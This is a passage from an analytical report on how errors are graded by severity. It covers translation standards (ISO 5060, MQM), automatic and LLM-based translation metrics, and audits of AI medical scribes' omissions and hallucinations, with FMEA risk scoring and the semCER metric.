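The evidence for this curve is the intuitions of a few managers, who were answering only about minor errors. The curve may describe one person reading a whole manual quite well. It fits less well when many people each read one page, because nobody sees the errors accumulate. It also makes the verdict depend on how the buyer divides the work. Ten chapters of 1,000 words with 10 points each would all pass separately, but together they would have 100 points against a limit of 35. For very short samples, the score is too uncertain to support a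 verdict.

### What ISO 5060 fixes and what it leaves open

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 5060, a standard for evaluating translations, in February 2024. Christopher Kurz, who led the project, and his colleague Ilona Wallberg told Rasmusson, in *ISO 5060*, that attempts in 2012 and 2019 had failed. This time the committee aimed to minimize complexity so that as many people as possible could use the standard. It gives guidance rather than requirements, so companies can follow it but can't be certified.

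ISO's *Translation services* (2023), the final draft of the standard, sets the vocabulary and general method. It defines errors by the project's specifications, as MQM does, so if a client wanted something but never wrote it down, its absence is not an error. A minor error does not prevent the text from fulfilling its purpose, a major error can, and a critical error does. To calculate the score, evaluators can measure the text's length in words, characters or lines.

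The buyer and the translation company choose the numbers. The published version, ISO's *Translation services* (2024), puts its scorecards in an annex of examples. Balbo writes in *ISO 5060:2024* that users can adapt these and decide for themselves what counts as critical, and she suggests that one wrong number in a medical translation might qualify. The draft also leaves open whether to deduct points each time an error is repeated. Two buyers could therefore both follow ISO 5060 and reach opposite verdicts on the same translation.

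Vaasa and Kurz suggest in *The Maze Runner* that a mistranslation might count for 2, 6 or 14 points depending on its severity, and they rate a text "sufficient" if it has between about 3 and 9 points per 1,000 words. In their example, one critical mistranslation (14 points) in a text of 2,650 words comes to 5.3 points per 1,000, so the text would be "sufficient" on its score alone. It fails only because they also say that any critical error must fail the translation immediately.

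ISO 5060 covers unedited machine translation as well as human translation, but it assumes a human evaluator and gives no guidance on using an LLM judge.

### How machine-translation researchers changed MQM

Researchers mostly want to know which translation system is better and don't need to accept or reject any particular text. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has used a version of MQM to compare systems since 2021. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes nearly all of the MQM framework, including the scoring, as a suggestion that users may modify.

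*RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) describes how WMT dropped the critical grade and kept neutral, minor and major errors at 0, 1 and 5 points. Researchers chose these weights for how consistently they ranked systems. A minor punctuation error counts for only 0.1 points. A sentence can lose at most 25 points, the penalty for five major errors or for one "non-translation", an output too bad to count as a translation.

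In the worked example above, the critical error would normally count as a fifth major error. The total would fall from 55 points to 35, and the critical error's share would fall from 45% to 14%. A system whose only error was a wrong drug dose would lose 5 points and rank above a system that made six minor errors. This may matter little when researchers average scores over thousands of sentences to compare two systems, but it makes the score a poor way to decide whether a hospital can use either one.

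More recently, WMT has moved to a protocol called Error Span Annotation. Annotators still highlight errors and grade their severity, but they then score the whole translation from 0 to 100 using their own judgement instead of fixed weights.

### Metrics that mark errors automatically

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers have built software to imitate it. Earlier metrics such as COMET give each translation a single score without identifying any errors. Newer ones mark the errors too, as Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), in *CompactQE*, describe:

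| Metric | How it marks errors | How it grades them |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | A trained model highlights the wrong words but does not name the type of error | Minor, major or critical, plus a score for the sentence |
| GEMBA-MQM | A prompt with three worked examples asks GPT-4 to list errors and their types | Converts the severity grades into a score |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | Prompts a large language model ten times, because its answers vary | Combines the ten scores |
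| MQM-APE | A language model lists errors, then corrects them | Discards errors whose correction does not improve the translation |
| CompactQE | A small language model lists errors, suggests corrections and rewrites the text in one step | Severity grades, plus a score from 0 to 100 |

Kim's own metric, RUBRIC-MQM, replaces the minor and major labels with a score out of 100. The language model scores each error using a written description of the scale.

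WMT's 2025 competition tested how well metrics locate errors by comparing the characters each metric highlighted with those that human annotators highlighted. The resulting F1 score combines the share of the metric's highlights that were correct with the share of the human highlights that it found. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. A metric that finds an error but gives it the wrong severity gets half credit, whether the rating is too high or too low. Underrating a dangerous error is usually the worse mistake, but the score treats both the same.

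### How well automatic metrics agree with people

The best automatic metrics are good at ranking translation systems. Guttmann and colleagues measured how well metrics agree with human scores on which of two systems is better, where 1 is perfect agreement. They used 18 to 20 systems in each of three language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.87 and GEMBA-MQM V2 reached 0.84, compared with 0.73 for COMET. Qwen3, an open model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, reached 0.83.

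These results count against Lommel and colleagues, who in 2024 rejected the idea that generative AI could measure translation quality. The evidence is closer to their other view, that scores for single sentences are too unreliable to use. Guttmann and colleagues found that the small models did much worse on individual passages than on whole systems.

A metric can also rank systems well even when its list of errors is unreliable. For Czech-to-German translation, Qwen3 reported about 44,000 errors. Guttmann and colleagues discarded half of them because the model had quoted words not in the translation or listed the same error more than once. They discarded only 7% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

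GPT-4o also graded severity poorly in Kim's tests. Kim gave it translations with the errors already highlighted, so it only had to classify them using GEMBA-MQM's instructions. In a set with equal numbers of major and minor errors, it called 64% major and 19% minor, and agreed with the human grade 53% of the time. In a second set, about half of the translations had no errors, and the model recognised none of them as correct. Kim suspects this was partly because the instructions didn't offer "no error" as a grade. RUBRIC-MQM offers that grade but still recognised only about 12% of the correct translations.

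Some of the extra errors are real, however. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) also found that language models marked more errors than people did. In one case, GPT-4o correctly marked "The battery is working" as a wrong translation of a Chinese phrase meaning that the battery was in use. Counting every disagreement with people against the model would therefore understate its accuracy.

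People don't agree very well with each other either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared four language models with human annotators across 70 language pairs:

| Errors | Two rounds of human annotation (F1) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and humans (F1) | Three other models and humans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Major | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10–0.17 |

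Gemini agreed with the human annotators on major errors slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement was low in both cases, so a text could pass or fail depending on which person or model marked it. None of the four models was among the strongest available when the results came out, and newer ones may do better.

There is much less evidence about critical errors. The human grades in Kim's tests were only minor and major, so the tests can't show how often a metric misses a critical error or grades it too low. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, against professional annotators, who also used only those two grades. xCOMET has a critical grade and agrees well with overall human scores, but critical errors are too rare to affect those scores much, so this agreement isn't evidence that xCOMET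 finds them.

Another line of research uses software only to detect whether a translation contains a critical error. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) compares language models of different sizes on this task and argues that standard metrics such as COMET miss distortions that change the meaning. Gladkoff and colleagues likewise cite industry experience in which automatic scores for single sentences missed major and even critical errors.

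For a buyer, one missed error can matter more than good agreement on all the others. If an automatic metric missed the critical error in the worked example and marked everything else correctly, it would have found 14 of the 15 errors, but the penalty would fall from 55 points to 30 and Parliament's quality mark would rise from 57 to 82. A rule that fails any text with a critical error wouldn't help, because the metric wouldn't have detected the critical error.

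Omissions are even harder to check. Missing text leaves nothing in the translation to highlight, so Guttmann and colleagues had to exclude omissions when they calculated F1, even though their models checked for them. A metric could therefore fail to detect a missing safety warning without lowering its F1 score.

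## How clinical documentation weights errors

A wrong entry in a medical record can mislead clinicians for years, so researchers who study AI scribes often grade errors by the harm they could do to a patient. They have no shared scheme comparable to the NER model for captions or MQM for translation. Most groups use their own scale, and they differ over who grades the errors and what they check the note against.

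### Where a scribe's errors come from

An AI scribe's microphones pick up the voices in the room, and software separates the speakers. Speech recognition produces a transcript, which a large language model turns into a note, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains. Many notes follow the SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment (the diagnosis) and plan. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products, most of which needed about a minute to write up a 15-minute consultation. The clinician remains responsible for checking and signing the draft.

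Some errors start in the transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language note in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and another in which the heart drug nebivolol became "patient reports no fun". A reader would probably notice both errors, so a plausible substitution is more dangerous. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found a note that replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

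Other errors arise when the language model condenses the conversation. In the same audit, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as "500mg up to four times daily", half the prescribed maximum. In another consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice but left out the diagnosis.

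The model can also add things that nobody said. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had only offered a choice between them. Physicians who used scribes in practice reported similar problems in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), including invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations.

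Transcript accuracy is an unreliable guide to note accuracy. Ha and colleagues found that some scribes produced excellent notes from slightly flawed transcripts, while others produced flawed notes from excellent transcripts.

### Why note-quality ratings don't isolate harm

According to *AI Scribes in Health Care*, evaluators often rate notes with the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which measures the general quality of a document. The PDQI-10 is a version for AI scribes with ten items, including accuracy, organisation, succinctness and usefulness. Raters score each item from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 50.

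A note that contains a tenfold overdose but is otherwise excellent scores 46 if the rater gives it 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes, and five had median scores of 45.5 or more, so this dangerous note would look typical of a good product. A strict rater might also mark it down for usefulness, but a harmless note could lose just as many points for being long and badly organised. Ha and colleagues' scale has the same weakness. It averages seven items scored from 1 to 3, so a note with the worst mark for accuracy and the best for everything else would still average 2.7.

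Draper and colleagues also scored the same notes by the severity of their errors. These scores correlated only weakly with the PDQI-10 total, but more strongly with the accuracy item alone.

Raters may also disagree about quality. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two sets of PDQI-9 ratings had a correlation of just 0.07.

Quality and safety overlap, however. One scribe in Draper and colleagues' test described a patient's rash, a suspected side effect of the blood thinner apixaban, separately from the heart condition the drug was treating. A clinician would have to connect the two before deciding whether to change the drug. The PDQI-10 penalises this kind of poor organisation, but a count of wrong or missing facts might miss it.

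### The Impact Score

Draper and colleagues gave the seven commercial scribes recordings of the same eight consultations. Actors played both doctor and patient, using briefs that clinicians had helped to write. The researchers compared each note with a human-checked transcript and counted omissions, hallucinations and factual inaccuracies. A factual inaccuracy was a statement that contradicted the recording, such as "one week" for symptoms that had lasted a year.

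Four doctors independently graded each error from 1 to 5, and the average of their grades became its weight, w. The researchers then calculated penalty points in two ways:

Linear Impact Score = w

Exponential Impact Score = e^w − e

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Subtracting it means that an error with the lowest grade costs nothing.

| Grade | Meaning | Linear points | Exponential points |
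|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Negligible, such as a brand name instead of the generic name | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3 | Alters details that a doctor may consider in diagnosis or treatment | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 | Alters crucial details, delaying diagnosis or affecting treatment | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | Leads to fatal consequences | 5 | 146 |

The score adds up the points for each error, so lower is better. If the doctors gave a 1 to each misspelling in notes A and B from the start of this report, and a 5 to the tenfold overdose, A would have 10 points and B would have 14 on the linear score, the same as under the gentle weights. On the exponential score, A would have 0 and B would have 146.

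Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. The doctors gave an average grade of 4 or more to 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies, but to only 5.3% of omissions. Omissions still accounted for 60% of these high-severity errors because they were so much more common.

A buyer who checked only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the serious errors, and the total error count would mostly reflect less serious omissions.

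The number of errors also varied by consultation, with a median of five for the rash and zero for the headache, so a scribe's score could change a lot with the choice of test cases. Draper and colleagues warn that neither the Impact Score nor the PDQI-10 has a validated threshold for clinical use. They also consider the Impact Score too laborious for routine use on many notes, because clinicians have to grade every error.

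### Grades from the treating physician

A quicker method is to ask the physicians who saw the patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, did this at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered to use an AI scribe produced 7,545 notes with it and assessed 356 of the drafts. Filling in the assessment form took a median of 38 seconds.

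On the form, the physician recorded any omissions, hallucinations, bias and "accidental inclusions", which are real details from the visit that the scribe included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. The physician graded each kind of error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm), assuming nobody corrected it. For example, reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram was a 2, and a wrong dose in the treatment plan was a 4.

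Each of the four kinds of error then had its own score, and the four scores added up to a total out of 4:

Score for one kind of error = 1 − 0.2 × severity

A note whose only error is a grade 4 wrong dose would score 3.2, the same as a note with one grade 1 error of each kind. The form also records only one grade for each kind of error, so the maximum penalty for five hallucinations is the same as for one.

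Physicians found an error of grade 4 or 5 in 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%). Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 notes with a potentially dangerous error scored 3 or more. The median score was a perfect 4.0. The total score is therefore a poor way to find dangerous notes, and the share of notes with a severe error is more useful.

### The clinical risk matrix

Draper and colleagues point out that a full risk assessment would also need to include the probability of each error. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) does this with a risk matrix adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. The researchers on that paper all worked for Tortus, which develops this kind of software.

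The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 mock consultations, mostly to test different prompts for GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and looked for relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

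Two of the researchers then assessed the clinical risk. One side of the matrix is the harm an error could cause:

| Consequence | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
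| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | – |

Errors are also rated by likelihood, which is very low if the error occurs less than 1% of the time, low up to 10%, medium up to 60%, high up to 90% and very high above that. Each combination of consequence and likelihood has a risk rating.

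In this invented example, an error's rating is its consequence (1 to 5) multiplied by its likelihood (1 to 5). Suppose a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy in two of 25 notes. The likelihood is low (2), at 8%, but the consequence is major (4) because the omission could kill one patient, so the rating is 8. If the scribe also gets the clinic's telephone number wrong in 20 of the 25 notes, the likelihood is high (4) but the consequence is a minor inconvenience (1), so the rating is 4.

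Like a matrix, a severity-weighted score combines severity with frequency, but it adds all the hazards into one total. A matrix rates each hazard separately, so a low risk from wrong telephone numbers can't offset a high risk from missing allergies. The disadvantage of a matrix is that its bands are broad. Halving the number of notes with missing allergies, from two in 25 to one, would leave the likelihood at low and the rating at 8. An increase from two notes to three would raise the likelihood to medium and the rating to 12.

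The likelihood bands are also hard to apply to small samples. If an error doesn't occur in any of 25 notes, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, so the test can't show that the likelihood is very low. The bands also measure the likelihood of the error rather than of harm, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist would almost certainly catch gets the same likelihood as an equally common one that nobody would check.

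The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Because each consultation has many sentences, even these low rates left 370 major errors across the 450 notes, or about four for every five notes. That total includes errors from some prompts that worked badly. For example, when one experiment had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 under an ordinary structured prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

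The researchers also used the grades to compare prompts. One revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, but most were minor, and it produced fewer omissions, both major and minor.

Other hospitals can use the two grades without the matrix. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital applied them to AI-drafted discharge summaries and classified 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

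### Omissions and hallucinations compared

The three studies that graded errors separately by type agree that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to be severe. They disagree about which kind accounts for more of the severe errors:

| Study | What counts as severe | Omissions that were severe | Hallucinations that were severe | Omissions as a share of all severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
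| Draper and colleagues | Grade 4 or above, out of 5 | 5.3% | 18.8% | 60% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Grade 4 or 5, out of 5 | 11% | 22% | 30% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Major | 17% | 44% | 77% |

The definitions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Asgari and colleagues, for instance, count a note that contradicts the conversation as a hallucination, while Draper and colleagues count it as a factual inaccuracy.

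But the way the evaluators checked the notes probably explains part of the difference. Draper's and Asgari's teams had transcripts, while Taylor's physicians relied on memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A physician working from memory can see a false statement on the page but will notice an omission only if they remember what is missing. The form Taylor's physicians used also recorded several omissions in one note as a single problem.

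*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) gives the same reason why omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. Researchers and medical residents read out scripts based on 11 real visits while two commercial AI scribes took notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes.

The two products had similar error rates, 3 and 2.8 per note, but a different mix of errors. Omissions accounted for 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 25% of the second's errors. Biro did not grade severity, so these results can't show which product was safer.

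### How the review standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues' audit is larger and more recent. They ran 142 consultations through three scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of doctors with actors, some were simulated encounters from a research dataset, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves, so none involved real patients.

Language models proposed 13,678 errors and filtered out the less important ones. Two models from different companies then reviewed the remaining 5,898, with instructions to reject any error they could defensibly reject. A third model decided when they disagreed. After this review, 618 errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one, or 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. The scribes had no access to patient records, and that access might have prevented some errors.

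A model also graded the findings as critical (would plausibly change clinical action or safety), supporting (makes the record worse without changing what happens next) or peripheral. It graded 476 of the 617 findings (77%) as critical. The earlier stages had already removed most of the less important errors, so this doesn't mean that 77% of scribe errors are dangerous. The audit has no weights or total score, and its main result is the share of notes with at least one confirmed error.

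That share depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues took the possible errors from 115 of the notes and reviewed them again using different standards:

| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, with a third to break ties | Reject if at all defensible | 27.8% |
| The stricter model alone | Reject if at all defensible | 27.8% |
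| The more lenient model alone | Reject if at all defensible | 54.8% |
| The stricter model alone | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 96.5% |

If a hospital required fewer than half of the notes to contain an error (an invented limit), the same notes would pass under the first two standards and fail under the others. Severity weights can't fix this difference, because an error the reviewer rejects never receives a weight.

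Clinicians' judgements suggest that the strict count is too low. Two doctors reviewed separate samples without knowing what the models had decided. One upheld 20 of the 21 errors the models had confirmed, and the other upheld all 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected items they saw to be genuine errors. The samples were small, and the doctors accepted almost everything they were shown, so they may have been too willing to agree that a flagged item was an error.

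The strict standard also changes the mix of errors. The reviewers confirmed 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions, partly because they did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. Omissions therefore made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 83.8% in Draper and colleagues' study. This difference is not good evidence that newer scribes leave out less.

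### What the different designs can measure

| Study | Consultations | Notes | Checked against | Who graded severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Acted | 56 | Transcript | Four doctors |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real visits | 356 | Physician's memory | The treating physician |
| Asgari and colleagues | Mock consultations | 450 | Transcript | Pairs of doctors, then two of the researchers |
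| Biro | Scripts from real visits, read aloud | 44 | Script that the resident had read | Nobody |
| Fox and colleagues | Acted, simulated or written for the study | 565 | Transcript | A language model, with samples checked by two doctors |

Acted consultations let researchers give several scribes the same conversation and check every word. But real visits have more interruptions and less predictable patients, so Draper and colleagues think their error rates may be slightly too low. Taylor and colleagues studied real visits, but their volunteers were early adopters, and most assessed fewer notes than they were asked to.

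An outside grader with a transcript can find more of the errors, but may not know which ones matter for a particular patient. A missing mention of weight loss might seem trivial to the grader but alarming to a doctor who already suspects cancer. The treating physician has that context, but is working partly from memory and judging a tool they chose to use. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also audited their own notes, and they considered the scribe safe as long as they checked each note before submitting it.

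The best design would probably combine the two by recording real visits, having outside reviewers find the errors, and having the treating physician help grade them. Taylor and colleagues suggest part of this for future work, in which several reviewers would check notes against recorded transcripts.

### Potential harm and actual harm

The severity grades in these studies measure potential harm. Taylor's and Asgari's teams explicitly graded errors on the assumption that nobody would correct them, although clinicians do correct many drafts. None of the five studies followed patients to see whether errors harmed them.

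Even potential harm has received little attention. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed how errors might harm patients. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question and want researchers to compare patients' outcomes with AI scribes and with other ways of taking notes. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* also lists the effect of scribe errors on health as a topic for further research.

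Some studies are closer to clinical practice but still do not measure harm. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe a hospital project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments had a negative effect on clinical decision-making. That figure reflects expert opinion of the drafts rather than patient outcomes. Fox and colleagues cite a randomised trial that covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, but the trial collected error reports through a survey and did not audit the notes.

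Measuring actual harm would be difficult because serious injuries are rare and a bad outcome can have many causes. As a more manageable step, Fox and colleagues propose giving clinicians notes with known errors to review at a realistic speed, then counting the errors they miss.

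## What a severity grade measures

Evaluators use "severity" for at least four properties of an error: how much it changes the meaning, how much harm would follow if nobody corrected it, how likely that harm is, and how likely someone is to notice and correct it. Most schemes grade one or two of these. For example, Taylor's physicians graded potential harm, while the heaviest penalty in the NER model for captions is for false statements that viewers have no reason to doubt.

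### One error with four different grades

Suppose a 60-year-old sees a doctor about tiredness. Neither of them mentions chest pain, but the AI scribe adds "no chest pain" to the note.

| Property | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning | Moderate | A question that nobody asked becomes a denial. Denying pain that the patient had reported would be a bigger change. |
| Harm if the error stands | Severe | A later clinician might rule out heart disease, and an untreated heart attack can kill. |
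| Likelihood of that harm | Low | Most tired patients have no chest pain, so the invented statement is usually true. |
| Chance that someone repairs it | Low | The phrase is routine and fits the rest of the note. |

An evaluator could therefore defend grading this error as either severe or fairly trivial. The nonsense phrase "patient reports no fun", which replaced the name of a heart drug in the Dutch note, destroys the meaning completely, but almost any reader would stop and check.

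If evaluators had real measurements, they could combine the properties:

Expected harm = number of errors × chance that nobody repairs one × chance that it then causes harm × size of the harm

Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes, 100 of which contain a made-up "no chest pain", and physicians delete 30 of these errors. If 2% of the remaining 70 lead a clinician to miss a heart problem, the scribe causes 1.4 missed diagnoses on average. If physicians deleted 90 instead, the average would fall to 0.2, although each error would mean the same as before and could do as much damage.

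Change in meaning, which is not in the formula, is a useful substitute for harm when evaluators don't know who will read the text or what readers will do with it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long tried to score severity separately from other properties of a failure. A military manual described failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and NASA and Ford later adopted it, according to ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019). A team lists the ways a process could go wrong and scores each one from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the result could be), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard the failure is to notice). Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

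A team might give the invented "no chest pain" 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which multiply to 243. If the missing heart drug had the same scores for severity and occurrence but only 2 for detection, its product would be 54. The team would deal with the invented "no chest pain" first, though both errors could do equal harm.

None of the three scores measures how often an uncorrected failure hurts someone. Occurrence measures only how often the failure happens. The worksheet in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) defines severity inconsistently. Its instructions define it as the likelihood that a failure will cause severe harm, but its key defines a 10 as the most severe effect. In its worked example, every failure has a detection score of 5, so detection does not affect the ranking.

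Multiplying the scores also creates problems. In the same example, giving patients drugs that a doctor has discontinued scores 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. Staff stealing narcotics and possibly working while impaired scores 5 × 5 × 10, also 250. The first failure scores twice as high for frequency and the second twice as high for severity, but these scores only give a rank, so a 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, therefore call the multiplication mathematically flawed. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced it with lookup tables, according to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, but some hospitals still multiply the scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign* did so for the handling of tissue samples during surgery.

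The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the method for hospitals. *Using Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis™* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) explains that the standard severity scale gave nearly every failure of care a 10, because almost any of them could injure a patient. The department's version has four grades of severity and four of probability, which combine into a hazard score from 1 to 16. The team asks whether the hazard is obvious and whether an effective safeguard already exists, instead of scoring detection, and can stop the analysis if either answer is yes.

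The probability scale doesn't suit AI scribes well. The VHA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* (2021) gives the top grade to anything that may happen several times in a year. The 31 physicians in the University of California, Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, so an error in one note per thousand would get the top grade. Nearly every kind of scribe error would get the same probability grade.

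Teams also find it hard to predict harm. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse how staff used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. Only 22 reports were relevant, and 13 of those matched a failure on the teams' lists. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but staff had reported no harm or minor harm from the matching incidents. This doesn't prove the teams wrong, because they were imagining how bad a failure could be, while the staff knew how each incident had turned out. So few incidents also can't rule out a rare death.

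Seven of the other nine reports were about missed doses. These were the most commonly reported failure, and neither team had thought of them.

### Grading errors by whether readers can recover

Nguyen and Zang built their character-level metric, semCER, around the chance of repair. A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, looks at each wrong, missing or extra character in its sentence and chooses one of five levels:

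| Level | Severity | What the error does to a reader | Example from the model's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Changes only the surface of the text | "3pm" becomes "3pM" |
| 1 | 0.25 | Creates a non-word that the reader easily corrects | "improving" becomes "imbroving" |
| 2 | 0.5 | Creates a real word that fits oddly, so the reader may notice | "left" becomes "lift" |
| 3 | 0.75 | Looks wrong, but the reader can't work out the original | "13th" becomes "23th" |
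| 4 | 1 | Reads perfectly and gives no sign that it is false | "1999" becomes "1989" |

The metric uses the probability, p_k, that the model assigns to each level k:

Severity of one error = sum over levels of (k / 4) × p_k

semCER = sum of the severities / characters in the reference

If the model gives level 1 a probability of 60% and level 2 a probability of 40%, the severity is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. Two errors with the same most likely level can therefore have different severities.

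The instructions tell the model that "Magnitude doesn't matter; what matters is recoverability." A wrong birth year gets the highest grade even if nobody will ever use it. By the same logic, changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 6 could be a level 4 error, while changing it to 5,000 might be only a 3, because a reader would realise the number was impossible. Someone grading harm "if not corrected" would rank those two errors the other way round.

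Nguyen and Zang tested semCER with readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese. They compared it with normalized character error rate, which ignores spaces, punctuation, symbols and capitalization and counts every remaining error equally. For single errors, the simpler alternative was a yes-or-no label for whether the error would remain after spaces, punctuation and symbols were removed.

| Test | Method | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
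|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with readers' grades for 80–87 single errors | Language model's severity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| | Yes-or-no label | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with readers' grades for 173–185 whole transcriptions | semCER | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| | Normalized character error rate | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with readers' choice between two transcriptions | semCER | 71% | 79% | 78% |
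| | Normalized character error rate | 58% | 80% | 60% |

For whole transcriptions, an ordinary error count that excluded trivial differences did at least as well as semCER. Which differences were excluded mattered more than how the rest were weighted.

semCER was more useful for choosing between two similar transcriptions in English and Chinese. But the researchers had picked pairs that semCER and the unnormalized error rate ranked in opposite orders, so the percentages don't apply to typical pairs. The severities were also good for deciding what to check first. The 10% of errors with the highest severity contained 81–92% of the damage that readers would have found by checking their own worst 10%. Sorting by each error's contribution to the ordinary character error rate found only 29–55%.

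Readers graded the errors on the same five levels as the model, so their agreement with it shows that the model applies the rubric much as people do. As Nguyen and Zang acknowledge, the agreement doesn't show that recoverability is the right thing to measure.

Recoverability may matter more as AI systems become more fluent. Older text-recognition software tends to make visible mistakes, such as "bv" for "by", while vision-language models may write "has" for "had". In printed German, 30% of the letter errors by general vision-language models formed another real word, compared with 4% for the older software. A spellchecker would miss those errors, and a hurried reader might too.

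### Whether omissions are milder

In all three studies of AI scribes that allow a comparison, graders rated a smaller share of omissions than of hallucinations as severe. The evidence from Davis is weak, however, because chance could explain the gap. Taylor and colleagues found that 7 of 64 omissions and 9 of 41 hallucinations had a grade of 4 or 5. Some omissions were also very serious. The physician gave a grade of 5 to one note's omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

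*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* offers some evidence that omissions are milder. Its audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. When six physicians wrote the same discharge notes by hand, they also left out the item missing from the AI draft in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that many doctors didn't consider it essential. This evidence about harm is indirect, because doctors can share a bad habit, and in the other 15 cases the physician thought the item worth including.

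The audit also found one invented procedure, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it from their notes, and the least experienced one left it in. An invented procedure is easier for a physician to catch than a missing symptom because it appears in the note.

Biro points out that a clinician has to remember the visit to notice the gap, which may be difficult after seeing several more patients. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI also tends to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide that something is missing.

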